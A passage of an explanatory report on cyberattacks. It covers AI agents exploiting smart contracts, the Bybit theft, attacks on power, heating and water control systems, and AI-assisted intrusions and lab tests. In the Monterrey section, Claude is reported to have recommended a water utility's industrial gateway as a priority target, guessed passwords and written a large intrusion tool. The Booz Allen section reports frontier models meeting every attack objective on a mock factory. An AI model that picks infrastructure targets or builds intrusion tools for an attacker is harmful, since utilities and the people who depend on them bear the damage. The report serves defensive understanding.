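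This contrasts sharply with the 56% on SCONE-bench a few months earlier. Part of the reason may be that agents on SCONE-bench started with a million coins, whereas those in the new test had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Thieves often do this with a flash loan, borrowing from a contract and repaying it within a single transaction. SCONE-bench also combined the best of up to eight attempts by several models. Peng and colleagues did their work partly at BlockSec, a blockchain security company that benefits if customers still want human auditors, but they published their code and data. They tested the models in late February and early March, and warn that later ones may do better.

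In June, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5, the best of the newer models they tested, scored 43.7% on exploitation across 200 cases, at $2.39 per case. A score of 100% would mean matching the real thief's profit in every case. The test was easier than the one with 22 thefts, because the agents were told what kind of flaw to look for and in which function. Without those hints, GPT-5.5 identified 37.5% of flaws. In only 23.4% of the cases that allowed a repair did it produce one that stopped the attack and left normal use intact. If this gap between exploitation and repair persists, these models will help thieves more than owners.

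Finding a flaw and profiting from it are also separate skills. *Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind SCONE-bench, tested mid-2025 models on 38 real cases, and the best model produced four valid exploits. In one case, a model worked out how to create unlimited tokens for free and stopped there. The human expert's version of the same attack then exchanged the tokens for ether, without which the attacker would have made no money.

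Peng and colleagues' 22 cases of real thefts come from a period of about three weeks, so thieves were exploiting flaws in contracts about once a day or more. In six of the cases, all or nearly all of the agents spotted the flaw, usually a plain mistake in a single function. A scan costing about a dollar would probably have caught those flaws before launch. Coding errors also still put larger sums at risk. In November 2025, a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers. Nobody has shown that AI helped with any of these thefts, but the thieves did not have to disclose whether they used it.

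### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. That is more than the total taken in all 541 thefts in Huang and colleagues' collection. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity it calls TraderTraitor.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which companies use for long-term storage because it is harder to reach from the internet. A smart contract controlled the wallet and released money only when several employees signed. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the employees made transfers through Safe, an outside company whose software collects the signatures. The thieves changed what the employees saw when they signed, rather than exploiting an error in the contract.

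The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) describes how the attack unfolded, based on an investigation by Safe and the security company Mandiant. On 2 February, someone registered a web address with a name suggesting stock prices. Two days later, a Safe developer with unusually broad access downloaded what looked like a program for simulating investments, probably because the attackers had tricked him. The program connected his laptop to that address. The attackers then took over his open sessions on Safe's cloud servers, which let them bypass the login checks, and worked during his usual hours so that their activity would not stand out. On 19 February, they added code to Safe's website.

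The security researcher samczsun, who took part in the response, writes in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* that the code was designed specifically for Bybit's cold wallet. When Bybit's employees next moved money to the wallet they used for daily business, they signed what they thought was an ordinary transfer, but the transaction gave the thieves control of the cold wallet.

The visible preparation lasted 19 days, but the attackers must have started earlier, because they already knew which supplier Bybit used and which developer to approach. According to samczsun, the same group had already robbed the Indian exchange WazirX by getting its engineers to sign away a cold wallet. There the attackers forced a transfer instead of waiting for a routine one, by emptying the daily wallet through repeated deposits and withdrawals until the engineers had to refill it. Like Schechter and Smith's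 serial thief, they reused a method that had worked, this time on a richer victim.

The attackers haven't said why they attacked the approval process, but the economics are fairly clear. The code of Safe's contract was public, and anyone who found a serious flaw in it could have become very rich, so any flaw that remained was probably hard to find. But the signers could already move everything, and the contract accepted a deceived signer's approval just as it would a willing one's. Attacking Safe also bypassed whatever protection Bybit had on its own computers. The MSMT, a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, found that the hackers had gone through outside suppliers in many of their recent large thefts, including those from Bybit, WazirX and the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin.

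This attack was far more sophisticated than the thefts from badly written contracts because of the attackers' patience, their research and the chain of steps they took from a developer's laptop to another company's vault. The sophistication didn't come from new technical discoveries, and samczsun knows of no case in which North Korea used a previously unknown software flaw against the cryptocurrency industry. Larger sums may not always attract more sophisticated attacks than this one's $1.5 billion did, since a rounding error was enough to take more than $120 million from Balancer. Together, the two cases suggest that thieves target the people who approve payments when they can't find an easier way in through the code.

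Even a long operation would have cost little compared with the amount stolen. If 20 people had worked on it for a year at $50,000 each, which are invented figures, it would have cost $1 million, or less than 0.1% of what the group stole. A state can pay that much in advance and continue through many failures, which an ordinary criminal usually can't.

A state's hackers also have less to fear from being identified than the person who robbed Grok's wallet. The FBI named North Korea as the culprit in the Bybit theft within a week and published dozens of the addresses that held the stolen funds. In early March, Bybit's chief executive said 77% of the funds were still traceable, though only 3% had been frozen. By September, according to the MSMT, North Korea had converted all of the funds into ordinary money.

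## Attacks on power, industrial and fuel systems from Stuxnet to 2025

Intruders in a power station usually find nothing to steal that compares with the money hackers took from Bybit for North Korea, even though a whole city may depend on the station for electricity and heat. Most of the automated systems that run such plants follow fixed rules and contain no AI model. But they have made important decisions without human approval for decades, so attacks on them provide a long record of how attackers respond to high stakes.

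### Why stopping a machine is easier than breaking it

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Much of it consists of *control loops*, in which a sensor takes a measurement and a controller compares it with a target, then adjusts a machine to reduce the difference. Operators monitor the process on screens and can also use them to give commands.

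Office computers hold information that thieves can copy and sell, and a company can usually replace a broken computer within days. Operational technology (OT) is harder to change. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) point out in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* that plants can alter their equipment only at long intervals, because any change might introduce an error, and that many rely on discontinued devices. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks.

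Suppose a controller runs the pump that feeds water to a boiler. An intruder who can log in to the controller can stop the boiler by switching the controller off. To wreck the boiler, he has to keep the burner lit while the water runs out. He must find out which of the controller's stored numbers is the water level, replace it with a false one, and keep the operators' screen looking normal. A separate safety switch probably cuts the burner when the water gets low, so he has to disable that too. He can learn how to do this only by studying this boiler or one very like it, and most mistakes would stop the boiler or alert its operators.

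E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) divides such attacks into two stages. (E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies, and SANS trains security staff.) Attackers first break into a control system, then develop, test and carry out a way to affect the process it controls. Many attackers can manage the first stage, but few have shown that they can deliberately cause a particular kind of damage.

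### Seven campaigns

| Case | Attacker | Goal | Preparation | Technique | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Reportedly the US and Israel, which have not acknowledged it | Damage Iran's uranium centrifuges | Years | Malware changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the change | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges destroyed |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | Cut off electricity | 6 to 19 months | Attackers took over operators' controls and opened circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
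| Ukraine, 2016 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | Cut off electricity and probably damage equipment | Probably months | Malware sent commands to the breakers itself | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | A Russian state research institute, according to US prosecutors | Disable the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant | Months | Malware altered the safety controllers | Two emergency shutdowns, apparently unintended |
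| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group | Ransom | About a week | An old password, then ransomware on office computers | The company closed its fuel pipeline for about five days |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | The Chinese state, according to US agencies | Be able to disrupt US infrastructure in a crisis | At least five years in some networks | Stolen passwords and ordinary administrators' tools | None known |
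| Poland, 2025 | A group linked to Russia, though investigators disagree on which | Destroy equipment and data | 11 days to nine months, depending on the site | Default passwords, damaged device software and file-destroying malware | A turbine stopped briefly, but no customers lost heat or power |

Russia and China deny the operations that others attribute to them.

Stuxnet is the strongest evidence that high stakes bring sophisticated attackers. The malware looked for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives, which matched Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and did not sabotage other plants it reached. The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, but the malware could travel on USB sticks, and it used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. It ran the centrifuges too fast or too slowly for short periods, weeks apart, while the operators saw normal readings.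 Investigators at Symantec estimated that the version they analysed had taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Ginter and colleagues estimated the damage at $2 billion to $3 billion.

Triton's developers also had to study specialised equipment, but their attack failed. They had written malware for one make of safety controller, a separate computer that shuts down a plant when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. If the malware had disabled that protection, a later change to the process could have caused an explosion or a release of gas. Instead, according to charges US prosecutors published in 2022, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. The failure led to the discovery of the malware. The developers knew the equipment well enough to write the malware, but they could not predict how it would behave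 in a working plant.

### The Ukrainian blackouts

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at a Ukrainian electricity company and opened circuit breakers while operators watched the cursors move on their screens. They struck two other regional companies at about the same time. The attackers disconnected more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), and about 225,000 customers lost power. The outages lasted between one and six hours, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026).

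The attackers used ordinary methods to get in. Employees received Word and Excel files by email and clicked to enable macros, small programs inside the documents, which installed malware. The attackers then stole passwords and entered the control networks through remote connections that apparently had no second login check, and there they used the companies' own control software. E-ISAC and SANS found no code in the attack that exploited a software flaw.

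The planning was more unusual. The attackers overwrote the built-in software of the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so operators could not reclose the breakers from the control room. They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off during the attack, which affected data centres and telephones. They also made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages, and erased computers in several departments. E-ISAC and SANS considered the attackers' long study of the companies a greater strength than their tools or technical expertise.

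How long the attackers studied is uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory dates the groundwork to 575 days before the blackout, when one of the companies received a malicious email. That email was part of a campaign against Ukraine's railway administration, so its senders may not have been planning a grid attack yet. E-ISAC and SANS think the attackers could have spent six months or more inside the networks.

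Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and operating the equipment by hand, and they still had to work this way more than two months later. The attack was serious for the three companies, but E-ISAC and SANS rated its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because only a small share of customers lost electricity, and only for hours.

The December 2016 attack in Ukraine was technically more advanced than the first. The malware could send commands to grid equipment in the equipment's own protocols, without anyone moving a cursor. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) describes it only as the malware "reportedly used" in the attack. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. If so, they probably hoped that equipment would be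 damaged when operators restored power. The attempt to disable the relays failed because of a programming error. The outage lasted about an hour, and the attack had a smaller effect than the first.

### One campaign, several levels of effort

The Polish attacks are especially useful for comparison because the same attackers targeted sites of very different importance within a few hours. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, described these attacks in January 2026. In August it added to its account a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

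The farms took the least work to attack. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, each had a firewall whose remote login was open to the internet and required only a password. Many of the controllers and other devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded damaged software onto some devices and deleted the files on others. At least part of this was done by a program that went through the devices in order of network address and stopped if it failed on one.

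Operators of Polish farms also tend to reuse accounts and passwords across sites. If the attackers used this, each additional farm would have taken little extra work, as in a mass attack. The damage cut the grid operators' connection to the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska thinks the attackers could have interrupted generation, although even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

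At the large heating plant, someone had been exploring the network since March. They looked mainly at computers with "scada" in their names (SCADA software supervises industrial equipment), and in July they copied the database of user accounts. CERT Polska could not confirm that these were the attackers who struck in December, but thought it likely because their interests were similar. On 29 December, the attackers set the plant's computers to run a *wiper*, a program that destroys files. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly different version the same day, which also failed.

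The attackers did better at the smaller plant, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They went from a wind farm's firewall to a mobile router that connected the farm to a private data network run by the electricity distributor. The network should have isolated its customers' devices from one another but did not. The attackers began scanning it on 18 December and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. They used this controller to enter the plant's own network, which they studied for a week. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way.

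On the morning of the attack, the attackers switched controllers to "stop" and set new passwords to keep the operators out. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment stopped. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customers lost heat. The Record reported that the operators initially blamed a contractor's error because maintenance was under way. The operators mentioned the shutdown to CERT Polska only for information.

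The stakes only partly explain how much effort the attackers put into each plant. The plant with half a million customers probably received the longest preparation, but the attackers used their most inventive route to reach a plant with far fewer customers, which they may have found only because they were scanning a network they had already entered. At each site they used what the defences had left open. Their success also depended more on the defences than on their patience, since months of work at the large plant achieved less than 11 days of work did at the small one.

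The attackers also didn't need to understand either plant in the way Stuxnet's developers understood centrifuges, because switching a controller to "stop" works on any process. Their study of the smaller plant was incomplete, since they tried to reach several motor drives through the wrong network port.

A language model probably wrote much of the wiper script used against the manufacturing company, which CERT Polska considers an opportunistic target. The script contained nonsensical comments. It also overwrote only about two thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but did so in a way that took longer than overwriting the whole file. If the attackers did use AI, it may have saved them work, but it did not produce a better wiper.

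The investigators disagree about who the attackers were. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely matched those of the group Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the company's 2026 annual report, names ELECTRUM, one of two groups that Dragos holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts. If Dragos is right, one of the most experienced groups in this field chose to rely on default passwords. Static Tundra was not publicly known to have carried out a destructive attack before, so if CERT Polska is right, inexperience might explain some of the mistakes.

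### Passwords, floodgates and a closed pipeline

Ginter and colleagues expect states to use the cheapest method that achieves their aim. A new tool or an unknown software flaw loses value once defenders have seen it, so states have a reason to save it for targets they can't reach any other way. Schechter and Smith applied the same reasoning to thieves, whose spending is limited by what they can steal rather than by a military budget. This reasoning would explain why investigators keep finding that experienced state hackers used stolen passwords and standard administrators' tools.

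A crude attack is also weak evidence that the attacker lacks skill. In 2025, hacktivists (people who hack to make a political point) opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small hydroelectric plant in Poland, in both cases by reaching controls that were exposed to the internet. They may have been amateurs, but ASIS International's *Connecting the Dots* reports that Dragos has seen state groups share infrastructure and intelligence with hacktivists since 2022, and that states may use hacktivist identities for simpler attacks. Whoever opened the floodgates did not need a sophisticated attack, despite the harm that misusing a dam could cause, because the controls were exposed.

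The attack on Colonial Pipeline was crude and did not touch the pipeline's controls, but it had a large physical effect. The company's pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In spring 2021, members of the DarkSide ransomware group entered its office network through an old remote-access account that required only a password. On 7 May they encrypted computers and demanded payment. The company itself shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the malware might spread to the controls, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel.

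Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The pipeline can carry some 100 million gallons a day, so at $2 a gallon, five days of fuel would have been worth about $1 billion, more than 200 times the ransom. Most of that fuel was delayed rather than lost, but the comparison shows how small a share of the value at stake the criminals could collect. They didn't need to know how a pipeline works, because a company that cannot use its office computers may pay whether or not its machines are still running.

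The most expensive attack of 2025 apparently followed the same pattern. It stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month and seems to have been ransomware. Ginter and colleagues put the cost to the British economy at $2.5 billion, about the same as their estimate for Stuxnet, a years-long operation against centrifuges.

### How many attacks have physical consequences

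Ginter and colleagues counted 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They included only deliberate, publicly reported attacks with consequences such as an outage, a production delay, damaged equipment or an injury. The count covers manufacturing, heavy industry, building automation, transport and critical industrial infrastructure, but excludes hospitals, telephone networks and shops. It includes attacks that reached only office computers if they disrupted physical operations, as at Colonial.

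The number of attacks on the machinery itself is therefore smaller. In earlier years, intruders directly disrupted operational technology (OT) in only about 30% of cases. In the others, companies stopped production as a precaution, or depended on office systems or suppliers that the attack had disabled. For 2025, most public reports were too vague to show whether OT was disrupted directly. Only seven of that year's 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining. States and hacktivists carried out 14, twice as many as in 2024, but that figure includes satellite navigation jamming that ran a container ship aground. Ginter and colleagues attribute most of the remaining attacks to ransomware, partly by inference, because many victims did not name a culprit.

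In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter describes the fall from 76 to 57 as the first in six years. The fall may be chance, since if attacks happened independently and at an unchanged rate, two successive years would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The doubling to 14 could also easily be chance. In *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, Peterson (2026) considers the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

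The count is certainly too low, as its compilers acknowledge. They treated the Polish campaign as a near miss and left it out, because nobody had disclosed the attack on the smaller heating plant when they published their report in March 2026. That attack stopped a turbine, which would seem to meet their definition. The stoppage might never have been recognized as an attack if the other attacks that day had not made CERT Polska suspicious. Dragos found that 30% of the incidents it investigated had begun with operational problems that the owners couldn't explain.

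Dragos says ransomware affected 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025. Waterfall's count of 57 attacks is less than 2% of that. The difference must come largely from what each company counts, since ransomware can affect an industrial company without visibly stopping its machines. Dragos argues that companies often record an attack on the computers that supervise machinery as an office incident. It also saw significant disruption to operations in every OT ransomware case it handled, but companies are most likely to call in such specialists when something has stopped working. Dragos and Waterfall both sell OT security, so they benefit when plant owners worry, although Waterfall did report a fall in its own headline figure.

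### Why there are so few

Criminals have little reason to take the difficult second step, because they can't sell a stopped turbine the way they can sell a stolen coin. If a criminal can extort $4 million by encrypting office computers, spending extra months to understand a plant is worthwhile only if it raises the ransom considerably.

Causing too much harm can also reduce a criminal's profit. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that hurting people is bad for business. After Colonial closed its pipeline, DarkSide announced that it wanted money and hadn't meant to cause problems for society. Within about a week it said it had lost control of its servers and was closing down, and in June US authorities recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom. In the profit formula from the first section, the fuel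 shortage added nothing to G but greatly increased the expected punishment. An ordinary criminal therefore has a reason to choose another victim when he can't profit from the higher stakes.

States can value the damage itself, but they may expect the other side to retaliate in kind. TechTarget compares this to deterrence between nuclear powers. The table fits this explanation fairly well. The state attacks that disrupted or damaged plants took place in Iran, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland, while intruders in the United States only kept their access. Deterrence is weaker in wartime. Five of the 14 attacks by states and hacktivists in 2025 were clearly part of the war between Russia and Ukraine, including one that stopped the Russian military from preparing consumer drones for use at the front. But Poland's NATO membership did not protect its heating plants. The attackers may have thought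 the damage too small to provoke a serious response, or hoped to do more than they did.

Physical effects are hard to produce and often don't last. Triton's developers accidentally set off the safety system they wanted to disable, and the attackers behind the 2016 blackout in Ukraine made a programming error. Ukrainian engineers could still close breakers by hand, and the Polish operators had backups. Manual controls and backups limit what an attacker can achieve, even if they don't prevent intrusions.

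### Access kept in reserve

Some of the most sophisticated intrusions do no measurable damage. In February 2024, US agencies warned that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had been pre-positioning itself in the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, so its activity was hard to distinguish from normal work. The agencies inferred that it was preparing to disrupt these organisations from its behaviour and its choice of targets, since many of the networks held little that a spy would want.

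Dragos reported in 2026 that several groups have gone further and begun to map control loops. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, these groups identify the computers engineers use to program controllers, copy configuration and alarm files, and learn enough about the process to interfere with it. VOLTZITE, which Dragos links to Volt Typhoon, investigated what makes processes stop. KAMACITE, which Dragos associates with the Ukrainian blackouts, examined operators' screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways in the United States between March and July 2025. Another group specialises in breaking in and then hands the access to VOLTZITE. Dragos says it observed such a handover directly.

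According to TechTarget, Dragos called this "the removal of the last practical barrier" to physical consequences, and took it as a sign that the hackers have orders to prepare for action. The copied files are good evidence that the groups want to understand the machinery. But Dragos is inferring the orders, and a state that only wanted to keep its options open would collect the same files. Part of the barrier also remains. Knowing what stops a process is enough to cause an outage, but Triton's developers knew much more than that and still could not control what happened.

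Keeping access in reserve can be a better use of it than attacking. Suppose an attack now is worth V to a state, and the same attack during a crisis is worth W. Let q be the chance that a crisis comes, and s the chance that the access still works when it does. An attack now would reveal the access and end it. Leaving aside the cost of staying hidden, the state should wait if

q × s × W > V.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outage in a crisis is worth 50 times as much to an attacker as one today, that the chance of a crisis is 10%, and that the chance of the attacker's access surviving until then is 60%. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3 times as much as attacking now. High stakes would therefore produce years of careful intrusion and no outages, and a count like Waterfall's would show nothing until the crisis came, when several outages might happen at once.

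Better detection lowers s. If defenders find most intruders and the chance of survival falls to 15%, waiting is worth only 0.75 times as much as attacking now, so the intruders would do better to attack while they still have access. But if fear of retaliation makes V, the value of a peacetime attack to the state, negative, the prospect of losing access gives the state no reason to strike early.

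## Water systems and industrial controllers: intruders who use AI

Unlike the state groups that map control loops, an intruder who broke into a Mexican water utility in January 2026 apparently did not set out to find industrial equipment. But the AI model that did much of the technical work found a possible way into the control systems and recommended attacking it.

### The gateway in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole vast amounts of official data and civilian records. One victim was the municipal water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material in late February and asked Dragos to examine what happened at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from that collection, most of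 them AI-written attack scripts.

The intruder seems to have wanted data. SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's findings lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids among the utility's exposed data. Nobody has established what the intruder meant to do with it. Gambit suggested a foreign government might be involved, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, but Dragos found no overlap with any group it knew.

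The intruder relied mainly on Claude. Once inside the office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about the network but did not ask about industrial equipment. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. It classified the gateway as valuable because it was connected to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. Claude did this within hours of the intruder gaining access, and Dragos thinks a person would have needed considerably longer.

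A single password protected the gateway. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords, both defaults and ones specific to the utility. Claude then directed two rounds of automated guesses, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. All the guesses failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached a control system or learned anything about how the plant was running.

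The attempt failed because the password was not on the list. The utility had apparently changed the default and not reused a password the intruder knew. The same approach could well have worked at a less careful utility, since the attackers in Poland got into a heating plant through a controller that still had its default password.

Claude also wrote the intruder's central tool, a program of 17,000 lines and 49 modules that it named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". The program collected passwords, searched databases and helped the intruder move between computers, and Claude kept revising it when parts failed. Its modules used attack techniques that were already public. A separate system for controlling hijacked computers went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut development from days or weeks to hours, although nobody has timed the same intruder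 working without it.

The attack therefore involved a lot of custom work. That work is poor evidence of the intruder's skill, at least with industrial systems, because Dragos saw no sign that the intruder knew anything meaningful about them.

### OpenAI's two statements

The intruder also used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's description of their part changed. In February, OpenAI said it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that broke its rules and that its tools had refused them, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). In May, it told Infosecurity Magazine that the intruder had carried out the campaign with other companies' models but had used GPT-4.1 "in parallel" to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).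 Dragos also found that GPT models had processed the stolen data and written it up in Spanish.

Both statements could be true if the models refused to give hacking advice but agreed to summarise documents. OpenAI called the analysis "inherently dual use", because people who investigate break-ins also need to sort through large amounts of data. A model given procurement records may be unable to tell whether the user stole them or is auditing them. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

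### More intruders who can recognise a control system

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers understand office networks than operational technology (OT). An AI model can now direct those attackers towards industrial equipment that they would have overlooked. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information, agreed in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It expected more attackers to be capable of targeting OT, but did not yet consider AI-enabled attacks autonomous or highly sophisticated.

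Dragos sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, but its assessment of the threat was restrained. As of May 2026, it had not seen attackers use AI that could disrupt infrastructure on its own, and it concluded that current models provided no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The intruder's models dated from February or earlier.

Recognising a control system also doesn't give an intruder a reason to attack it. In the profit formula, Claude lowered the cost of finding the gateway but didn't raise the capturable value. Someone who wants government records gains little by controlling a pump, which may be why this intruder gave up after two rounds of guesses.

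### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were targeting Siemens' S7 series of *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), a widely used type of industrial controller (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026).

The agencies state as fact that the attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers in the United States and exploit default or weak passwords. They also say the attackers use AI to write scripts from public information. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and can read or change a controller's memory, settings and program. They rely on an open-source library and known flaws. The agencies describe attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, as in Monterrey, rather than finding new ones.

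The agencies infer that the attackers are "likely" studying their targets and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption, which would be pre-positioning. They report that the attackers have read and written data on controllers, but leave open whether this was reconnaissance, a test or preparation for an attack.

The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that such tools require. They don't measure the reduction or explain how they know AI wrote the scripts. They may have evidence they can't publish, and the claim fits what Dragos found in Monterrey. Still, the advisory is better evidence that attackers use AI for this work than of how much it helps them.

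The advisory does not name an attacker, a country or a victim, and it reports no physical damage. It lists damaged equipment and manipulated safety systems among the possible consequences of unauthorised access. The headline of Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* goes further and blames criminals, although the article calls the attackers unidentified.

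### The attacks on Minnesota's water systems

About three weeks before that warning, attackers had disrupted water systems on a much larger scale. On 26 and 27 July, they targeted the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The water plant in Braham went offline. Workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. The city of Plymouth disconnected controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran those sites by hand.

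On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Attackers had reached Rockwell Automation controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some places lost water pressure or flooded. At least one organisation also found changes in its controllers' project files. According to The Hacker News, the agencies did not connect these incidents to the ones in Minnesota. The timing and type of target make a connection plausible.

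US intelligence agencies thought Iran had probably carried out the Minnesota attack, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). However, the federal government had not officially confirmed who was responsible as of 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* reports that the authorities detected no ransom demand, which makes a financial motive less likely.

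Nobody has publicly attributed any of these water attacks to AI. The Siemens advisory doesn't either, because it concerns another manufacturer's controllers and doesn't mention Minnesota. Attackers could have used AI without leaving any trace at the utilities. In Monterrey, investigators know how much Claude did only because Gambit recovered the intruder's own files. But the attackers of the water systems wouldn't have needed AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has attacked American controllers since at least March 2026 and that US agencies believe is linked to Iran. The group connects to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's own configuration software, without exploiting any flaw.

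The reported method, like the stop commands in Poland, required little or no understanding of the process, so it suited a mass attack. The flooding and loss of pressure may have happened simply because operators could no longer correct their equipment.

In an earlier warning, on 22 July, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported a more dangerous kind of attack, in which Iranian hackers had altered the programs inside controllers so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting its operators. Operators might then miss dangerous levels of chemicals, for example (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). To cause a particular harm this way, attackers would have to know what the program controls and which changes matter.

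### Tests on a factory built for the purpose

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of AI models against real industrial equipment. It built an isolated network in Virginia to simulate a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including controllers, operators' screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no engineering documents or advanced guidance on operational technology. They had to wait for human approval before exploiting a flaw or moving anything, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

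Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that frontier AI models met all eight objectives in the lab test. In one run, a model breached the outer defences and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. Another gained administrative control of a robotic arm, mapped its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it. According to the article, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could.

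They also recovered from mistakes. One model changed the wrong version of the operators' display, noticed that nothing had happened, and found the version in use. It discovered that one gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. From there it could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings.

Firewalls and the separation between parts of the network slowed the models. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way.

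Booz Allen's test is good evidence that a model can now get from an office network to working machinery without an industrial specialist to guide it. The eight successes on eight objectives can't be used to estimate a success rate for real plants, because the company, which sells cybersecurity services, chose the objectives and built the network. Moving a robotic arm as instructed also doesn't show that a model could wreck a production line.

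### Nearly 17,000 tests of planning

Sabin (2026) reported a larger study on 21 October in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models, which it did not name, on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Six were *frontier* models, the most capable available, and four were *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the open-weight models came from the United States and two from elsewhere.

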